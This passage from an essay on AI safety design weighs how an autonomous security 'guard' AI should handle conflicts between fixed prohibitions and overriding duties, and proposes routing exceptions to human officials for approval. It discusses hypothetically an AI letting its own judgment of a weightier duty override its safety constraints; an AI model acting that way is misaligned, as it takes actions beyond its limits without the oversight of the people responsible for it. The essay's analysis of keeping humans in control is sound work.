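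Designers could instead rank the guard's duties. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns which moral reasons take priority. In one test case, it can save a drowning person only by risking pushing someone else off a bridge. According to the paper, the rescue may be morally required, but one would hardly call it safe. The agent's designers could teach it to put safety constraints first or to let a more important duty override them. Ranking the guard's duties would likewise make its designers choose explicitly between never crossing a boundary and crossing one when necessary, but the choice would be just as hard.

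In the discussion under his proposal, davidad defends fixed prohibitions on more practical grounds. He observes that people have greatly reduced bad behaviour by writing laws, which draw increasingly formal lines around what definitely counts as bad. This is a good argument for clear rules, but laws work alongside judges, juries and prosecutors, who can decline to apply them to a case nobody foresaw. D'Alessandro similarly notes that most people would conclude their moral theory was wrong if it recommended human extinction, but we can't count on an AI to do the same.

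The guard's designers could therefore let people decide the exceptions. The guard would stop what it can through the hosts, then send its evidence on the other 100 machines to officials with legal power to approve an entry. At two minutes per machine, one official would need over three hours, but ten could finish in 20 minutes. With the break-ins spread over ten hours, at most about 17 would happen in those 20 minutes. Two minutes may be enough to approve a pause that the owner can end in the morning, but not to judge whether to wipe a firm's records.
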